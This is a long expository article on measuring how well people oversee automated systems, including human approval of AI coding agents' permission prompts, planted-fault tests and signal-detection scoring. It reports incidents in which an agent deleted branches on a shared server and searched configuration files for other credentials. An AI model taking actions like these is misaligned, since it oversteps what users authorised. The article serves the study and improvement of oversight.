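1. A person is monitoring an automated system.
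2. The person checks it less than some standard requires.
3. Performance suffers observably, usually because the person misses a failure or reacts to it late.

Deciding how much an overseer should check is harder than measuring how much they do. A log can show how often they looked, and a test can show which failures they missed, but neither shows how often they should have looked. An overseer who opens forty files a day may be opening too many, too few or the wrong ones.

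The requirement of an observable effect is also awkward because someone who never checks anything does not meet the definition until the system fails. A tester would like to find this person earlier, so the shortfall in checking is worth measuring separately from its consequences, even if it should not be called "complacency" until both have been observed.

### The 1993 experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence of this kind of complacency. Forty people operated a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch. The share of malfunctions it detected stayed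 constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. So the failures were visible enough, but people missed them when they had other tasks.

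High reliability alone cannot explain the result, because the constant condition included a routine that was always unreliable. Perhaps people who see a system behave the same way for a while settle on how often to look at it, whereas changes in reliability lead them to keep reconsidering.

The experiment is good evidence for the first and third conditions, but it does not define how often people should have checked the monitored systems. Every glance at those systems took attention away from tracking and fuel. People with constant automation may have looked too rarely, or they may have looked about as often as the whole job justified while the others looked more than they should have. Detection rates on one task out of three cannot show which explanation is right.

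### What a missed failure proves

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not show that somebody was complacent unless we know the best rate of checking and can show that the person checked less often than that. In a passage quoted in *Complacency*, a page by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, they add that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

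If a warning light stays on for ten seconds, and an overseer has so many other displays to watch that they can look at it only every 30 seconds, they will miss two out of three warnings even if they keep to that schedule perfectly. Fixing this requires a light that stays on longer, or a sound, because the overseer can't look more often. A colleague who looks only once an hour will miss nothing in a week without warnings, so the number of missed warnings doesn't by itself show whether someone is checking often enough.

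According to SKYbrary's aviation-safety entry *Complacency*, whether people notice a signal depends on how often they look, how far the signal stands out from the noise, and how much evidence they want before acting. Someone can therefore look as often as they should and still miss a faint signal. The entry also describes claims of complacency as nearly impossible to disprove, because writers define the term through equally vague ones such as overconfidence or self-satisfaction.

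Accident statistics have the same weakness. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and incidents involving track workers back to 2005 and found that the most common factor was "complacency and over familiarity", at 75%. Aerossurance acknowledges that investigators may have used the phrase as a convenient label. If nobody established how much checking each situation called for, the 75% mainly reflects how investigators classify accidents.

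Signal theory offers a starting point for calculating how often an overseer should check a gauge that moves continuously. To follow a reading whose fastest swing up and down takes a minute, the overseer has to look at least twice a minute. This minimum doesn't account for the attention that looking takes from other tasks. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* accounts for this by assigning penalties to how people divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, then calculating the strategy with the lowest penalty.

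Applying the model to data from an earlier experiment showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, as measured by the penalties the model assigns. Although this resembles complacency, their monitoring became more efficient over time, and complacency should make monitoring worse as people get used to a system that works. The model also implied that the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. That result probably depends on the penalties chosen, and it is hard to accept as a general rule because a system that fails more often usually deserves more attention. An advantage of the model over simply calling people complacent is that anyone who disagrees with the penalties can change them and recalculate.

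### Comparing what people opened with what they needed

J. Elin Bahner, Anke Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, a group in Berlin, gave a more practical reply by asking what people need to look at instead of how often they should look. They used the simulated space capsule described earlier, in which operators have to click on each reading to see it. Once a task analysis has determined which readings can confirm or refute a diagnosis, researchers can count from the click log how many of those readings each person opened.

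Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, analysed 23 engineering students who supervised the capsule for 100 minutes. Fourteen faults occurred. The aid diagnosed eleven correctly, failed to report two and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last. The researchers scored each check as

verification score = relevant readings opened before the repair order / all relevant readings.

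A person who opens three of five relevant readings scores 0.6, which was also the participants' average over the first nine faults. 74% of participants followed the wrong diagnosis when it came. Those who caught it had averaged 0.89 on the first nine faults, compared with 0.49 for those who missed it.

This result is useful because the aid was right on all nine of those faults, so even before any error occurred, the score separated the people who would catch the later one from most of those who would not. However, 74% of 23 is 17 people, so the figure of 0.89 comes from only the other six.

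The same study used a cruder measure of how much people checked the aid's alarm. The researchers counted how many readings people opened per minute during the two minutes before each fault, when the aid showed nothing wrong. Half of the participants had experienced missed alarms in training, and they opened more readings than the rest (19 per minute compared with 14). When the alarm first failed, 18% of them missed the fault, compared with 80% of the others. But the count did not differ significantly between the individuals who noticed that fault and those who missed it. The count also ignores which readings were needed, so someone who opens many of the wrong ones gets a good score. The null result is weak because the sample was so small, but it is a reason to prefer a measure that checks the readings people open against a list of those they need.

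People who followed the wrong diagnosis did not differ from the others in how much they had looked around during the quiet periods. Checking an aid's diagnoses and checking whether its alarm works are evidently separate habits, so a tester needs a separate list for each function the overseer is supposed to check.

### Relevant and necessary checks

Whether an overseer is judged to check enough can depend on how many checks are counted as necessary. In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues distinguished the readings that were relevant to a diagnosis from the fewer that were necessary to confirm it beyond doubt. The simplest faults required two readings, and those of medium difficulty required three or four. The hardest required two readings and two control actions, whose effects showed which of two possible causes was correct.

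Forty-two students worked with one of three versions of the aid through three 40-minute blocks, each with six correct diagnoses. Over the blocks, they opened fewer of the relevant readings but kept making about 93.5% of the necessary checks. A tester who counted all the relevant readings would have reported growing complacency, while one who counted only the necessary checks would have reported that people were learning to check efficiently. Counting only the necessary checks seems the better standard, since they were enough to settle each diagnosis.

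However, people fell below their average on harder faults, making 91.1% of the necessary checks for the hardest faults compared with 97.6% for the simplest. The drop was largest among people whose aid also carried out the repair. They opened the readings but tended to skip the control actions, which took more effort.

The aid gave its first wrong diagnosis at the end of the third block. Eighteen of the 42 followed it, although 13 of 14 students working without an aid identified the same fault correctly. By the information-sampling measure, only 7 of the 18 had checked too little. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to tell that the aid was wrong.

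People who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Those who missed it spent the same time as usual, which suggests that nothing on the screen had surprised them.

The researchers ran a second experiment with 88 students to test what people took in from the readings they checked. They stopped the simulation once each person had accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, then asked which readings the person had checked and what these had shown. Eleven people accepted the diagnosis, and six of them had not made all the necessary checks. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen, including three who said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower. Only the fifth knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling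 their readings.

A tester who applies the information-sampling measure to a coding agent can also use the follow-up question. For example, after a developer opens and approves a database script, the tester can occasionally close the script and ask which table it would have changed.

A list of necessary readings defines a complete check but does not establish whether every diagnosis needs one. In these experiments, the researchers decided this by warning participants to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. But checking may have taken participants more time than it saved. The aid was wrong once in 19 diagnoses. If a wrong repair takes two minutes to put right, perfect checking saves about six seconds per diagnosis (120/19 ≈ 6.3), while looking at three readings for three seconds each takes nine. Full checking makes sense if participants act as though a crew were breathing the oxygen,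 but a student who skips a reading may simply be treating the task as a simulation.

### When a check is worth its cost

Outside the laboratory, an overseer usually has more to check than time to check it. A standard for real work therefore has to include costs and benefits. It needs four quantities for each item:

- p, the chance that the item contains a fault;
- d, the chance that a check reveals the fault if there is one;
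- L, the loss if the fault gets through;
- c, the cost of the check.

Without a check, the expected loss is pL. With a check, the overseer pays c and still suffers the loss when the check fails to reveal the fault, so the expected cost is c + p(1 − d)L. The check is the cheaper option when

p × d × L > c.

L and c have to be in the same unit, such as minutes of work or money. L should include only what the overseer saves by catching the fault in time. If checking sometimes leads people to reject sound items, c should include the expected cost of those rejections. The value of d depends on the overseer as well as on the evidence, since some people looked at the nitrogen flow without taking it in. It may well fall during a long day.

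In this example, the developer's agent is adding account deletion to a web shop and sends 200 permission prompts in one day. All the figures below are invented for illustration, and L and c are in minutes. The last column shows how many of the requests the developer checked before deciding.

| Request | Number | p | d | L | c | p × d × L | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | 120 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.009 | 5 |
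| Edit a file within the task | 50 | 0.02 | 0.7 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 20 |
| Install a software package | 20 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 600 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| Change the customer database | 10 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 2,400 | 5 | 57.6 | 4 |

For a database change, the expected benefit of a check is 0.03 × 0.8 × 2,400 = 57.6 minutes, and the check takes five. For an installation, the expected benefit is six minutes, and the check takes two. Checking an edit is expected to save slightly less time than it takes, and checking a file read far less. The developer should therefore have made 30 checks, one for each installation and each database change. They made 16 + 4 = 20 of these, or 67%.

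The total number of checks would have been misleading. The developer made 45 checks, which is 50% more than the standard requires, but 25 were on requests that did not need one, and ten required checks were missing. The unnecessary checks wasted less than three minutes in total. The missing checks led to an expected net loss of about five and a half hours, nearly all of it from the six unchecked database changes.

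The 67% also overstates how well the developer checks, because it gives equal weight to an installation and a database change. To correct this, a tester can weight each required check by its net benefit, which is 4 minutes for an installation and 52.6 for a database change. All 30 checks together are worth 606 minutes, and the 20 that the developer made are worth 274, so the weighted score is 45%. It makes sense to report both scores, since the unweighted one is easier to understand and the weighted one better reflects how much each check matters.

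The tester also has to decide what counts as a check. For a database change, a complete check might consist of reading the script, confirming that a recent backup exists, and confirming which copy of the database the script will run on. The tester can then calculate the verification score from the Berlin experiments for each request. A developer who only glanced at the script would score one third.

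If the required checks would take three hours and the overseer has one, nobody could meet the standard. The overseer should start with the checks that have the highest expected benefit per minute. A tester should compare the overseer's checks with the best ones possible in that hour, and report the two-hour shortfall separately as a staffing problem. Otherwise the tester would be blaming the overseer for the design of the job, which Moray and Inagaki warned against.

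### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

The simplest statistic on permission prompts is the share that people approve, but a high share can look like poor oversight even when few requests should be rejected. Suppose the developer in the example approved 194 of the 200 requests, or 97%. On the figures in the table, the expected number of faulty requests is 0.12 + 1 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.82, or less than 1%. An overseer who rejected every faulty request and nothing else would approve about 99%, so the developer was, if anything, a little too strict.

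An approval rate becomes more informative when the tester knows how many requests were faulty. The catch rate cannot exceed the share of requests rejected divided by the share that were faulty:

catch rate ≤ (1 − approval rate) / share of faulty requests.

If 10% of the 200 requests were faulty, the developer's six rejections caught at most six of the 20 faulty requests, or 30%. If 3% were faulty, there were six, and the developer may have caught all of them or none.

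Even a catch rate of 30% would not establish complacency, because the developer may have opened every request and been unable to see what was wrong. That would be a problem with d, and would call for clearer prompts or more training. Approval rates don't establish complacency either, because they record decisions rather than the checking that comes before them. An overseer can approve everything after careful reading, or reject a tenth of all requests at random.

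### When nobody knows how often the agent errs

Of the four quantities, p is usually the hardest to know. A tester can find c by timing a check, and can measure d by seeing how often people find faults that the tester already knows about. A team can roughly estimate L from past incidents. But p, how often an agent makes a harmful request, depends on the task, the instructions and the model, and many of the agent's errors may never be discovered.

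The verdict can change a good deal with p, even though the log of what the developer did stays the same.

| Assumption about p | Checks required | Required checks made |
|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 30 | 20 (67%) |
| Edits are faulty 3% of the time instead of 2% | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| Installations are faulty 0.5% of the time instead of 2% | 10 | 4 (40%) |

The tester can avoid estimating p exactly by calculating how large it must be for a check to be worthwhile. This break-even value is c/(dL), which is 1 in 42 for edits, 1 in 150 for installations and 1 in 384 for database changes. The tester then only has to judge whether p is above or below it. For edits, a check is worthwhile if p is 3% but not if it is 2%, so a tester should not criticise anyone over edits. For database changes, skipping the check would be reasonable only if the agent got more than 383 out of 384 right, so the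 criticism that the developer skipped six of ten holds under almost any plausible estimate of p.

Experience with the agent can slowly narrow down p. Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple estimate, (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k faults in n requests. It assumes that every fault rate was equally likely before any evidence, which is pessimistic for a good agent. Under this rule, a developer could stop checking each edit after 41 sound ones in a row. For database changes, it would take 383 sound changes in a row, or about 38 working days at ten a day.

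People tend to be persuaded by much less evidence. Aerossurance describes a team of track workers near Doncaster who walked back from their work site in May 2015 while trains were still running. Nothing happened, so they assumed they could do the same after lunch, and had a near miss. Laplace's rule puts the chance of trouble on the next walk at one in three after a single uneventful one. Nobody should take that number literally, but one success is very little evidence when the possible loss is a life.

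Only requests that somebody has verified should count towards n. If the developer approves a database change unread and nothing bad happens that week, the change may still have corrupted records that nobody has opened yet. An overseer who stops checking therefore also stops learning whether checking is needed. Besides possibly revealing a fault, each check provides information about p. The rule p × d × L > c leaves out the value of that information, so it somewhat understates the case for checking a new agent, or an old one after an update. It is worth checking a few requests at random even when they don't meet the rule, to keep the estimate of p current.

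A fair assessment of overseers uses the value of p they could reasonably have believed at the time. After an accident, everyone knows the item was faulty, so any skipped check looks inexcusable. In the second Berlin experiment, some participants saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start. Over the next 20 correct diagnoses, they made 97.4% of the necessary checks, compared with 92.0% among people who had seen no error. By Laplace's rule, one error in 21 diagnoses suggests a fault rate of about 9%, and none in 20 suggests about 5%, so both groups were responding sensibly to what they had seen. This makes testing difficult, because an overseer who discovers an error early in a test will raise their estimate of p and then check more carefully than they would on an ordinary day.

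## Planting faults to see whether the overseer catches them

Testers plant faults and record which ones the overseer stops. This lets them calculate a catch rate, which they can't do from ordinary work because nobody knows how many faults the overseer let through. Each planted fault tests looking, understanding and noticing together, so a miss doesn't show which of the three failed.

Catch rates depend heavily on the design of the test. In two 2026 studies, people answering an AI agent's permission prompts caught 14% of the dangerous requests in one and 45% in the other. The two groups may have been about equally good at telling dangerous requests from safe ones. Much of the difference could come from how readily they refused requests, which depends partly on how many dangerous requests people expect and what they lose by refusing a safe one.

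### Fictional weapons in airport baggage

Airports have planted faults for more than twenty years. Real bombs and guns almost never appear in the baggage X-rays that security officers inspect, so daily work cannot show which officers would spot one. A technique called threat image projection inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a weapon into the images of 1% to 4% of bags. An officer who suspects something presses a button and immediately learns whether the system inserted a weapon. If it did, the officer inspects the bag's image again with the inserted weapon removed, in case the bag also contains a real one. Otherwise, colleagues examine the bag further.

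Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these trials from 728 officers at one European airport over four years. The system inserted weapons into 2.9% of bags, and the officers knew it was monitoring them.

The first result concerns reliability, the share of the differences between officers' scores that reflects real differences between them and not luck. When the weapons were hard enough to find, about 100 trials per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. Decisions about individuals call for at least 0.8, and this took 214 trials on average. The figures followed a standard formula closely: if a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

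kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The formula also works for shorter tests. With ten trials instead of 100, k is 0.1 and the reliability falls to about 0.19. If developers differ from one another about as much as security officers do, a company that plants ten faults per developer will learn almost nothing about which developers are better overseers, though it may still learn something about the group as a whole.

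The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Officers found 79% of the items in 1,184 of these covert tests. An officer whose detection rate for fictional weapons was one standard deviation higher than another's had about 1.5 times the odds of finding a real item. But officers detected a larger share of the fictional weapons than of the real items, so an officer who detects 90% of fictional weapons would not necessarily find 90% of real ones.

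One reason is that planted weapons can look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 images. They judged that 24% had visible flaws, such as a bomb passing through the heel of a shoe, and 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. About a third had at least one of these problems.

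The signs of editing evidently inflated the airport's detection rate far less than the use of sparsely filled bags, where weapons are easier to find. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed the images to 83 other officers. Weapons at an odd angle to everything else were easier to find, but removing this flaw would have lowered the detection rate by only about one percentage point. Excluding images of sparsely filled bags lowered it by about ten points. Someone who tests overseers of coding agents should therefore worry less about whether a planted command looks slightly artificial than about whether it appears alone in a short prompt or in the middle of a long script.

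Three other weaknesses of the airport method also apply when people oversee AI agents. Detection rates rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether officers had become more skilled or had seen the same weapons before. Officers may also assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it inserted nothing. Finally, the airport has no usable false-alarm rate, because officers stop many bags for legitimate reasons such as oversized liquids.

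### Choosing the fault and the moment

A planted fault should resemble the faults the overseer is there to catch. For permission prompts, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) usefully distinguishes two kinds of dangerous request. Some are recognizable from the prompt itself, such as a request to send money to a forbidden recipient. Others look harmless unless the overseer knows what the agent did earlier. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, and the file name doesn't show that the file contains raw rows.

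People who could see the full history still approved 32% of requests of this second kind, compared with 21% of requests whose fault was visible in the prompt. The groups are small, but the difference is in the expected direction. A test that uses only blatantly destructive commands will miss overseers who cannot follow what the agent has been doing.

Real incidents are a good source of realistic faults. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several from the company's log. In one, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and the agent deleted branches on the shared server. In another, the agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Each action looks like reasonable problem-solving that went further than the user had authorised.

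The next choice is how often to plant a fault. People miss more targets when targets are rare, mainly because they become more inclined to say that nothing is there. Hossain and colleagues made half of their requests unsafe, so their participants had good reason to be suspicious. A test with one fault in a hundred requests is closer to normal work but takes much longer, since planting 30 faults requires 3,000 requests. The timing within a session matters too. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on aviation security, cites a study of threat-projection data in which detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. Planting faults only in the first few minutes would not have revealed that decline.

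Testers also have to decide what to tell people. Airport officers know that the system will test them but not when, which is fair to them and may also keep them more alert. Any extra alertness helps if the testing continues indefinitely, but if the aim is to learn how people behave without a test, announcing it is a problem because it changes their behaviour. Keeping the faults secret avoids this but deceives people, so it requires an ethics review and an explanation afterwards.

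A planted fault must also do no damage if the overseer misses it. The simplest method for permission prompts is to change only the text the overseer sees, so that approving the prompt runs the original, harmless command. If the overseer refuses, the tester has to reveal the substitution and let the original command go ahead. Otherwise the overseer may conclude that the agent attempted something dangerous and distrust it from then on.

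Once a person notices a fault, they check more carefully, as in the second Berlin experiment, and they may suspect a test. Each person can therefore catch only one fault without having been alerted by an earlier one.

Testers can still plant more than one fault per person. Someone who misses a planted fault and isn't told about it is still unwarned when the next one comes. Testers should report the catch rate for first faults separately from the rate for faults that came after a catch. The rate for first faults describes ordinary oversight. Catching a fault puts people on guard, so the later rate is closer to what they can do when alert.

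### Attention checks in code completion

Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, planted faults in a tool that suggests single lines of code as a student types. The tool occasionally suggested a line that did not fit what the student was doing, such as one that decreased a counter the program had to increase. A student who accepted the line unchanged failed the attention check. The students did not know about the checks, and a university ethics board had approved the deception. The study analysed data from 55 students, who had an hour to write one program.

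Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions by pressing the tab key also failed a larger share of the checks, with a correlation of 0.73. Part of this correlation is built in, because failing a check means accepting a planted suggestion, and the acceptance rate counts planted suggestions along with the others. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence that quick acceptance is careless than its size suggests. A student who never accepted anything would pass every check without reading any suggestions. To tell careful students from those who accept few suggestions, the researchers would also need to know how often each student rejected correct ones.

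Failed checks were only weakly related to how well the program worked (a correlation of −0.17). Students who ran their code more often also tended to fail more checks. Perhaps some of them accepted lines quickly and relied on tests to find the mistakes. That can be sensible when writing a small program, but it would be a bad way to supervise an agent that deletes files. A tester should therefore decide in advance when a fault counts as missed. For an edit, this could be when the developer accepts the finished change, but for an irreversible command it has to be when the developer approves the command.

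### Scoring catches together with false alarms

Signal detection theory combines the two rates. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed it for people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to monitoring AI systems in general. The theory assumes that every item looks more or less suspicious to the overseer. Faulty items look more suspicious on average, but some sound items look as suspicious as some faulty ones. The overseer stops every item that looks more suspicious than some threshold.

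If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1 and 16% gives about −1. An overseer who stops faulty and sound items equally often has a d′ of 0, however many faults that catches. A second number, c, describes the threshold:

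c = −½ × (z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)).

A positive c means that the overseer leans towards approving. Here, a hit is stopping a fault, but studies differ in their definitions. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for example, counts accepting correct advice as a hit. Switching between these two definitions reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged.

Hossain and colleagues report both rates, so a reader can calculate d′. Each of their 80 unpaid volunteers saw one of four kinds of permission prompt and made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. The d′ values below come from the pooled answers of the 20 people in each group.

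| What the prompt showed | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 23 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 33 s |

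The better prompts helped people tell unsafe cases from safe ones, but also made them more willing to refuse. At the first group's false-alarm rate of 8.3%, a d′ of 1.77 corresponds to a catch rate of about 65%. By this estimate, roughly a third of the improvement from 45% to 76% came from the greater willingness to refuse. The effect of moving from the log to the final design is also uncertain. After adjustment, unsafe approvals fell by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

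*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), in which language models act as the overseers, uses two refinements that are also useful for studying people. The first is a correction for rates of 0% or 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of stopped items and 1 to the total in each group before calculating the rates. The second is to ask why the overseer stopped an item and count separately the catches that name the real fault, because a suspicious person will sometimes stop a faulty request for an irrelevant reason and may not stop the next faulty one.

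### Anthropic's controlled test

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest planted-fault test of people supervising a coding agent. In the auto mode of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a language-model classifier reviews risky actions in place of the user. Anthropic wanted to know whether this was at least as safe as asking people.

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed.

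The testers refused 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate did not change with session length. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed only six that they refused.

The classifier mistakenly let 116 commands through, and the testers caught six of these (about 5%), compared with about 15% of the commands that it blocked. This suggests that we can't rely on people to catch what the classifier misses, which is where a second check matters most.

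With 1,053 people, the main figure has a margin of error of only about two percentage points, so chance is not a serious concern. It is less clear how well the figure applies to developers at work, because the testers had no stake in the code. Approving a deletion in a throwaway environment may have no consequences for the tester, so by the rule in the previous section, checking may not have been worth the effort. Developers whose own production database was at risk might check more carefully. On the other hand, the commands were clearly dangerous and many real faults are subtler, so the test may also overstate how well people catch faults.

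Each tester encountered only one planted fault, so no earlier fault had put them on guard. This is a strength of the design, but it also means the test cannot show whether everyone catches about one fault in seven or a seventh of people catch every fault and the rest catch none. An employer would want to train everyone in the first case and choose the right reviewers in the second.

For the same reason, the 17% catch rate at the start and the 5% rate after 50 prompts come from different people. The comparison is fair if the experimenters randomly assigned when each person saw the fault. Otherwise, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the beginning. A decline is still plausible, because participants interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described growing less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts, especially under time pressure.

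The most important gap is the false-alarm rate, which Anthropic did not publish for the testers. The closest substitute comes from its production data, in which users approve 97% of permission prompts. If nearly all real prompts are sound, users wrongly refuse at most about 3% of them. Combining the two figures gives

d′ = z(0.136) − z(0.03) ≈ −1.10 + 1.88 ≈ 0.8.

This is only an illustration, because the 13.6% comes from paid testers and the 3% from users doing their own work. The testers' d′ would be about 1.2 if they refused 1% of sound prompts, and zero if they refused 13.6% of them.

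A d′ of 1.2 is almost what Hossain and colleagues' participants achieved with the plainest prompt, but those participants caught 45% of unsafe requests. If they had refused only 1% of sound requests instead of 8.3%, the same d′ would have given a catch rate of about 14%. The difference in catch rates between the studies may therefore reflect how much people expected unsafe requests more than how well they could recognize them. Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, while participants in the other study saw the dangerous command among routine ones.

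The false-alarm rate would also help explain the decline. If it fell from 3% early in a session to 0.5% later, d′ would have stayed at about 0.93, and the testers would have become more willing to approve but no worse at recognising danger. If it stayed at 3%, d′ would have dropped from about 0.9 to about 0.2. In either case they let through 95% of the dangerous commands late in a session. But a reminder that some requests are dangerous might fix a greater willingness to approve, while a weaker ability to recognise danger calls for better prompts or shorter sessions.

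Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but as the previous section showed, careful users of a reliable agent could approve just as often. The company also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Users therefore do not agree to everything they see, but a plan is more open to disagreement about taste and priorities than a request to run a command is. The two rates are weak evidence of how carefully people read plans or command requests.

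Anthropic was also explaining a product decision, and it chose the commands, the comparison and the figures to publish. Its other data offer some support. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and these percentages exclude unflagged sessions.

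An independent experiment found a much smaller difference between people and software. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people without a software background on the simulated day of agent actions mentioned earlier. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, and the participants had nothing to do but supervise. The published figures imply that people who approved each action blocked about 60% of the overreach and that automated review blocked about 54%, a difference that could be due to chance. A third group, which had written standing rules beforehand, blocked only about 40%.

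The two results are compatible. Anthropic's test is good evidence that people who are busy with something else and expect nothing dangerous will approve most dangerous commands, but poor evidence of how well a careful reviewer can do. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### More confidence without more catches

Planted faults can also test whether a new display improves oversight. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser to carry out tasks. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The researchers used only mistakes that the agent had made itself, which avoids the problem of unrealistic faults.

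In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once with the existing display, a long list of the agent's steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none arrived at the correct answer.

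The second study compared three ways to summarise finished work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was used with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. The participants' explanations are more informative than the ranking, because those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart shows the overall process clearly but obscures mistakes within individual steps.

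For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the list of requirements and linked each item to the relevant step and screenshot. Every participant judged four answers with the old interface and four with the new one, and half of each set were wrong. Overall accuracy was 72.9% with the old interface and 77.1% with the new one, which the researchers do not consider a meaningful gain.

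According to the published averages, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the old display and the same number with the new one, although they found the errors somewhat faster with the new display. Accuracy improved only because they wrongly rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one.

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 out of 7) than with the old one (3.6). The interval around this effect only just excludes zero, but the direction is worrying. The list showed a green tick whenever the agent had recorded a requirement as met, even when the record was wrong. An overseer who has just seen a row of green ticks probably will not look again or ask a colleague, as an unsure one might.

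This study also shows how much a few answers can change d′ when the numbers are small. With the correction for extreme rates, d′ is 1.4 for the old display and 2.2 for the new one. This apparently large improvement comes entirely from two answers. Testers should publish the raw counts next to any d′ so that readers can see how few answers a difference may depend on.

### What a perfect score proves

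Small numbers are just as misleading when an overseer does well. Suppose a developer catches all 30 faults that a tester has planted. If the developer's true miss rate is m, the chance of this happening is (1 − m)³⁰, provided the faults are independent. For a miss rate of 10%, it is about 4%. The usual 95% limit is the miss rate at which the chance falls to 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

So the perfect score is consistent with a developer who misses almost one fault in ten. When someone catches every planted fault, the upper limit on their miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of faults. Showing that somebody misses fewer than 1% would take 299 catches in a row. At one planted fault per hundred requests and 200 requests a day, that is about 150 working days, and the developer would no longer be unwarned after the first catch. The limit also covers only faults like the planted ones,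 so a developer who has caught 299 destructive commands may still approve the file of invoice rows.

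## Testing whether the overseer can take over

Catching a fault helps only if the overseer can then correct it. In December 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, tried to direct the flight computer to a beacon called Rozo, which their chart labelled R. In the computer's database, R was a different beacon, near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned left, away from Cali. According to *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley's slides for the Royal Aeronautical Society, the crew needed more than a minute to notice that they were off course, then spent several minutes trying to work out what had happened. They corrected the original mistake by turning back towards Cali, but they had kept descending, and nothing suggests that they knew how close the mountains were. The aircraft hit one soon after the ground-proximity warning sounded.

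The crew would have passed a test that checked only whether they noticed the error, or even whether they reversed it. A takeover test has to establish whether the overseer makes the situation safe and how long that takes.

### Endsley and Kiris's experiment

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies written rules to reach a decision. They compared five levels of automation:

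1. The person decided without help.
2. The system recommended an option and the person decided.
3. The system chose an option and carried it out if the person agreed.
4. The system carried out its choice unless the person vetoed it.
5. The system decided and acted alone.

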